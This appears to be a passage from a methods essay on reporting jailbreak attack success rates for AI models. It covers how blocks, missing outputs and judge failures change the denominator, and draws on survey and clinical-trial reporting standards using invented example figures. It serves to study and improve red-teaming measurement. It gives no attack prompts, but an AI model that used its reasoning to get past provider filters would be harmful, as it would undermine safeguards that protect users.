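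When an attack produced an incomplete or invalid prompt, Maple and colleagues replaced it with a valid one from another attack in the same category. This keeps the number of prompts constant, but the success rate no longer measures the original attack alone. Suppose an attack produces a valid prompt 70% of the time and works on 20% of those, while its substitute works on 40%. The combined prompts succeed 26% of the time. Someone who used only the first attack would succeed 14% of the time, because its invalid prompts would fail.

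Replacing invalid prompts is reasonable when measuring how a system responds to a category of attack, because they provide little information about the system. When ranking attacks, however, invalid prompts should count as failures of the attack that produced them.

TukaBench lacks some results because the provider withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the study. Akinode and colleagues kept the results they already had, but Grok results for isiXhosa, one of the seven African languages, were missing. They therefore left isiXhosa out of every model's main average so that all the averages cover the same six languages.

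The published isiXhosa results for several other models show how much leaving out the language matters. Including isiXhosa raises the average success rate for DeepSeek-3.2 from 18.5% to 19.8% and lowers it for Llama 4 Maverick from 21.9% to 20.9%. Llama 4 Maverick still has the higher rate, but the gap shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.1. For Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate stays at 10.8% while the share of deflected replies rises from 25.8% to 29.2%, so the six-language average makes the model look better at understanding African languages than the seven-language average does.

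A more detailed table in the same study instead leaves isiXhosa out of the averages for Grok-3 and Grok-4.3 only. This uses more of the data, but the averages for Grok-3 and GPT-4o, for example, then cover different sets of languages. Akinode and colleagues could also have kept all seven languages in the main comparison and left out the withdrawn models. That would be better for a study of African languages, while dropping isiXhosa is better for comparing Grok with other models.

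## How to report the denominator

A jailbreak study can avoid most of these problems by publishing six counts for each model and attack: successes, unsuccessful attempts that the model understood, provider-side blocks, incomprehension, missing outputs and judge failures. Readers can then calculate the rate they need, which they can't do from a single percentage.

### Decisions before the test

The tester should first define the success rate they are estimating, precisely enough to determine how to count each outcome. A block counts as a failed jailbreak in the service's rate, but it leaves the model's own result unknown, so a tester estimating the model's rate has to switch the filter off or report a range.

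The tester should set the exclusion rules next, before anyone sees a success rate. The rules should cover the number of retries, the length limit, replies that the judge can't label, and how much missing output would make the tester drop a model. A tester who chose the rules afterwards could put either of the invented models ahead, since Model A's 1,000 attempts gave five rates between 12.0% and 27.0%. A small pilot helps show which failures the rules need to cover. If a new kind of failure turns up later, the tester can still add a rule, but should disclose the addition in the paper and also give the result without it.

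The tester logs every attempt in its own row during the test, with the goal, attack, model, number of retries and outcome. These rows contain no harmful text, so the tester can publish them even if the replies stay private. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a poorly defined rate afterwards unless they logged the data in great detail. Chouldechova's team ran new experiments for their paper because reanalysing logged data was not enough.

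Reporting counts only by model can hide differences between attacks. Suppose Model A faced two attacks, with 500 attempts each. The first had 40 successes and 280 blocks, and the second had 80 successes and 20 blocks. Over all attempts, the second attack's success rate is twice the first's, at 16.0% against 8.0%. If blocked attempts are excluded, the first attack's rate is slightly higher, at 18.2% against 16.7%.

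A study that reports a rate per goal also needs to report how many goals had no success and at least one missing result, because the missing results could change the outcome for those goals.

### The two invented models, reported in full

| Outcome (illustrative figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 120 | 150 |
| Understood non-success | 380 | 750 |
| Provider-side block | 300 | 0 |
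| Incomprehension | 150 | 50 |
| Missing output | 50 | 50 |
| Judge failure | 0 | 0 |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Rows with zeros should stay in the table, because a missing row could mean that nothing happened or that nobody counted. The outcomes also must not overlap. *EnigmaForge* has a useful table of filtered, failed, invalid and answered attempts for each model, but its columns overlap. For Claude Opus 5, the 176 filtered and 424 answered attempts add up to all 600, so the 35 invalid replies must be among the answered ones. For MiniMax M3, the filtered, failed and answered attempts add up to only 597. The other three may be among its 15 invalid replies, but the table doesn't show whether they are.

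The next table gives the all-attempts rate, the adjusted rates and the bounds, calculated as in the discussion of missing outputs.

| Measure (illustrative figures) | Share removed, A and B | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 0% and 0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Without missing outputs | 5% and 5% | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Without missing outputs or blocks | 35% and 5% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Without missing outputs, blocks or incomprehension | 50% and 10% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
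| Bounds for the service | 0% and 0% | 12.0–17.0% | 15.0–20.0% |
| Bounds for the model without a filter | 0% and 0% | 12.0–47.0% | 15.0–20.0% |

The all-attempts rates also need their sampling margins, which are 2.0 points for Model A and 2.2 for Model B.

Even if none of Model B's missing outputs were successes, at least 30 of Model A's 50 missing outputs would have to be successes to erase Model B's lead. That is a success rate of at least 60%, compared with 12.6% for Model A's other attempts. Such a high rate is very unlikely if a random network fault caused the losses, but more plausible if long, harmful answers were timing out.

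A paper could report the result in two sentences:

> As offered to customers, Model A gave harmful answers to 12.0% of attempts and Model B to 15.0%, with 1,000 attempts each. 50 outputs are missing from each test, so the true rates could be as high as 17.0% and 20.0%. Model A's provider blocked 300 attempts, while Model B has no filter. Without its filter, Model A's rate could be anywhere from 12.0% to 47.0%, so these results cannot show which underlying model is easier to jailbreak.

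### What existing guidance leaves open

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity). They recommend defining a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources.

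Their recommendations don't cover blocked or missing attempts. Their definition of success requires a reply, so if Model A's blocks arrive as errors, 350 of its 1,000 attempts can't be scored under it. A rule for these attempts would fit naturally in the conditions of the attack, since those could state whether the filter is on and how many retries the attacker gets.

They also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack where it may differ. This would reveal wrong labels but not missing ones. In one case they describe, a judge labelled replies containing only technical markers as harmful, and the researchers filtered those replies out. The description doesn't make clear whether the researchers counted the filtered replies as failures or excluded them from the total.

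Nguyen and colleagues come closer to a rule in their October 2026 study, which ends with a list of records others would need in order to check a success rate. The list includes failed calls, retries and outputs that nobody could interpret. It also includes separate counts of calls to the target model, the model that writes the prompts and the judge, because attacks with the same number of replies can differ greatly in cost.

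Another researcher could calculate most of the rates discussed here from these records. But the list doesn't specify whether a failed call belongs in the denominator or whether it uses up one of the attacker's tries. The second question can matter a great deal, as the earlier example with an 80% block rate showed. Nguyen and colleagues divide by a fixed 50 goals in their own tables, so a goal with no usable reply would count as a failure. They don't claim to have all the records on their list, and they name the lack of saved attempt histories as a limitation.

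Official guidance is less developed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft by NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, excludes red-team testing, refusal testing and the interpretation of results from its scope. Some of its advice still applies, such as defining what a test measures before running it and recording every change to the procedure, including changes to prompts to reduce refusals.

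### A medical benchmark that explains its gaps

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with the text of the rule, for a total of 7,952 answers. Epstein left 38 of them unscored and listed the reasons.

| Reason | Unscored cells |
|---|---|
| The supplied rule was out of date (one question, all 28 models) | 28 |
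| The program could not read Claude Fable 5's reply | 4 |
| The program could not read Claude Sonnet 5.5's reply | 2 |
| The provider timed out | 3 |
| The provider rejected the call because of a rate limit | 1 |

Epstein also calculated that if unreadable replies counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5's score on the questions answered from memory would fall from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%. The changes are small because only three of the unreadable replies came from that part of the test. Readers know this only because Epstein published the figures.

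The benchmark also gives accuracy over all questions and over only those the model answered. Kimi K2.6, which declined 14.7% of the questions, trails DeepSeek V4 Pro over all questions (61.8% against 63.2%) but leads on answered ones (72.4% against 67.7%). A jailbreak paper could report its all-attempts and adjusted rates the same way.

One of Epstein's exclusions would be a poor model for jailbreak tests. Epstein left out Qwen 3.8 27B, which returned 67 empty replies out of 284, because its score would have been based on a biased subset of questions. That is sensible in a test of knowledge, but in a jailbreak test many empty replies could be blocks, so the same rule could remove the best-protected services from the comparison. It would be better to keep such a service in the table, with its counts and bounds.

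Epstein's experience also shows how hard it is to fix rules in advance. Epstein planned a pass mark of 90% but raised it to 95% after seeing results. The paper reports the change and notes that the verdict on the leading model is undecided at either mark. The program that applies the rule gives no verdict while any cell is unscored, so Epstein had to apply the rule by hand. A rule for a large test should specify how much missing data is allowed.

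### Outcome codes in survey research

Survey researchers have long had to decide how to count phone numbers that nobody answers. *Standard Definitions* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sorts every sampled case into four groups: interviews, eligible people who gave no interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. It defines six response rates, which differ in how they treat partial interviews and cases of unknown eligibility.

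Suppose a survey has 400 complete interviews, 400 eligible non-respondents and 200 phone numbers that may belong to eligible households. Response Rate 1 includes all 200 unknown numbers in the denominator and gives 40.0%. Response Rate 5 excludes them all and gives 50.0%. Response Rate 3 includes an estimated share e of them, so with e = 0.5 the rate is 400 ÷ 900, or 44.4%. AAPOR requires researchers to explain how they estimated e and forbids choosing it to boost the rate.

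AAPOR considers the statement "the response rate is X" unacceptable because it doesn't identify which of the six rates the researcher used. It requires researchers to name the rate and prepare a table of the final codes for all cases. Jailbreak studies could adopt both rules almost unchanged.

The formulas transfer less well. A response rate describes how the fieldwork went, while an attack success rate is the finding itself. Counting unanswered calls differently doesn't change the share of respondents who support a policy, but removing blocked attempts from the denominator raises the attack success rate. The survey category of unknown eligibility also has no real counterpart in jailbreak testing, because the tester wrote every prompt and knows it belongs in the test.

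The nearest equivalent of a response rate is the share of attempts that produced a labelled reply, which is 65% for Model A and 95% for Model B. AAPOR cautions that a response rate alone can't show how much error non-response causes, and the same is true of this share. For example, Model A's low figure doesn't matter if the goal is to estimate the service's jailbreak success rate and most of the attempts without a labelled reply were API blocks.

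### Intention-to-treat analysis

The all-attempts rate includes every prompt the tester sent in the denominator, just as an intention-to-treat analysis of a randomised trial includes every patient in their assigned group. Some patients stop taking the drug or never start, but leaving them out would be another case of conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

Trial reports also have to account for every patient. The flow diagram in CONSORT (2025), the reporting standard for randomised trials, has spaces for the number of patients in each group who received the treatment, dropped out or were left out of the analysis, with reasons. The checklist includes the number of patients analysed for each outcome. A similar diagram for Model A would start with 1,000 attempts, subtract 300 blocks and 50 missing outputs, and end with 650 labelled replies.

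The EQUATOR Network's *21b. Definition of who is included in each analysis*, a guide to one item on that checklist, advises researchers to say exactly whom they included and avoid labels such as "modified intention-to-treat". "Valid responses" is equally vague in a jailbreak paper, since it could exclude timeouts alone, or blocks and garbled replies as well.

*E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, makes the most useful distinction for jailbreak tests. It separates missing data, such as an outcome nobody recorded, from intercurrent events, such as a patient switching drugs. Intercurrent events happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. By analogy, a provider's block is an intercurrent event and a lost reply is missing data.

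Under the guidance, researchers decide in advance how to treat each kind of intercurrent event. With a composite strategy, they count the event as a failure, which suits blocks when the estimand is the service's rate. With a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened without the event, which suits the model's rate. They must then describe the hypothetical situation exactly, because "if the filter had not blocked the prompt" could mean that the filter was off or that the attacker reworded the prompt until it passed, and the two could give different success rates.

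The analogy with clinical trials has limits too. Intention-to-treat analysis protects the balance that random assignment creates, but most jailbreak tests assign nothing at random. Their comparisons are fair because every model gets the same goals. Researchers who keep all randomised patients in the analysis also still have to decide what to assume about those whose outcomes are missing, so a jailbreak tester who adopts the principle still needs bounds on the success rate.

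Jailbreak testers can also give a saved reply to another judge or, with an open model, run the same prompts without the filter. A doctor can't treat the same patient again from the same starting point, so leaving those results unknown is harder to justify in jailbreak testing than in medicine.

### Reading a paper that gives only one rate

When a paper gives a single success rate, readers can often work out whether its denominator is complete and how much the rate could change.

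1. Calculate how many attempts or goals the study planned, using the same unit as the reported rate.
2. Check whether the rate is possible with that total. For example, a study with 200 goals, each tried once, can report 22.0% or 22.5% but not 22.3%, so some goals must have left the denominator.
3. Search the methods, appendices and code for words such as "valid", "filtered", "error" and "skipped". If the study tested a commercial service and never mentions blocks, it may still have had some.
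4. Find out how the judge treats replies that miss the point. With keyword matching, the true rate could be lower by their whole share of the attempts.
5. Calculate the lowest and highest rates that the excluded attempts allow.

Readers can check whether a published rate is possible with the stated denominator. Claude Fable 5's 82.2% in AusClinBench can't come from all 137 scored questions, because 112 correct answers would give 81.8% and 113 would give 82.5%. It comes from 111 correct answers out of 135, the total Epstein reports. The check is less useful for large tests, since almost any rate with one decimal place is possible with 1,000 or more attempts. It also fails if the published figure averages several rates.

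If the reported rate is r and a share e of attempts was left out, the rate over all attempts is between r × (1 − e), if none of the omitted attempts would have succeeded, and r × (1 − e) + e, if all of them would have. Suppose the study with 200 goals left out 16 blocked goals, as noted in an appendix. The reported 22.3% is then 41 successes out of 184, and the rate over all 200 goals is between 20.5% and 28.5%.

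If the paper doesn't give e, a reader can try several values. The table does this for a reported rate of 24.0%.

| Share left out (illustrative figures) | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.8% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 39.2% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 62.0% |

The last row matches Model A, whose adjusted rate was 24.0% after the tester excluded half of its attempts. Knowing the reasons for the exclusions narrows the range. The 150 replies showing incomprehension were failures, which lowers the maximum from 62.0% to 47.0%. The 300 blocks also count as failures in the service's rate, which lowers its maximum to 17.0%.

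Readers can also apply the earlier condition for a reversal to published adjusted rates. If a paper reports 24.0% for Model A and 16.7% for Model B, Model A has the higher all-attempts rate only if its share of attempts kept is more than about 70% of Model B's (16.7 ÷ 24.0). A reader who suspects that Model A's share was smaller than that needs to ask the researchers for their counts.
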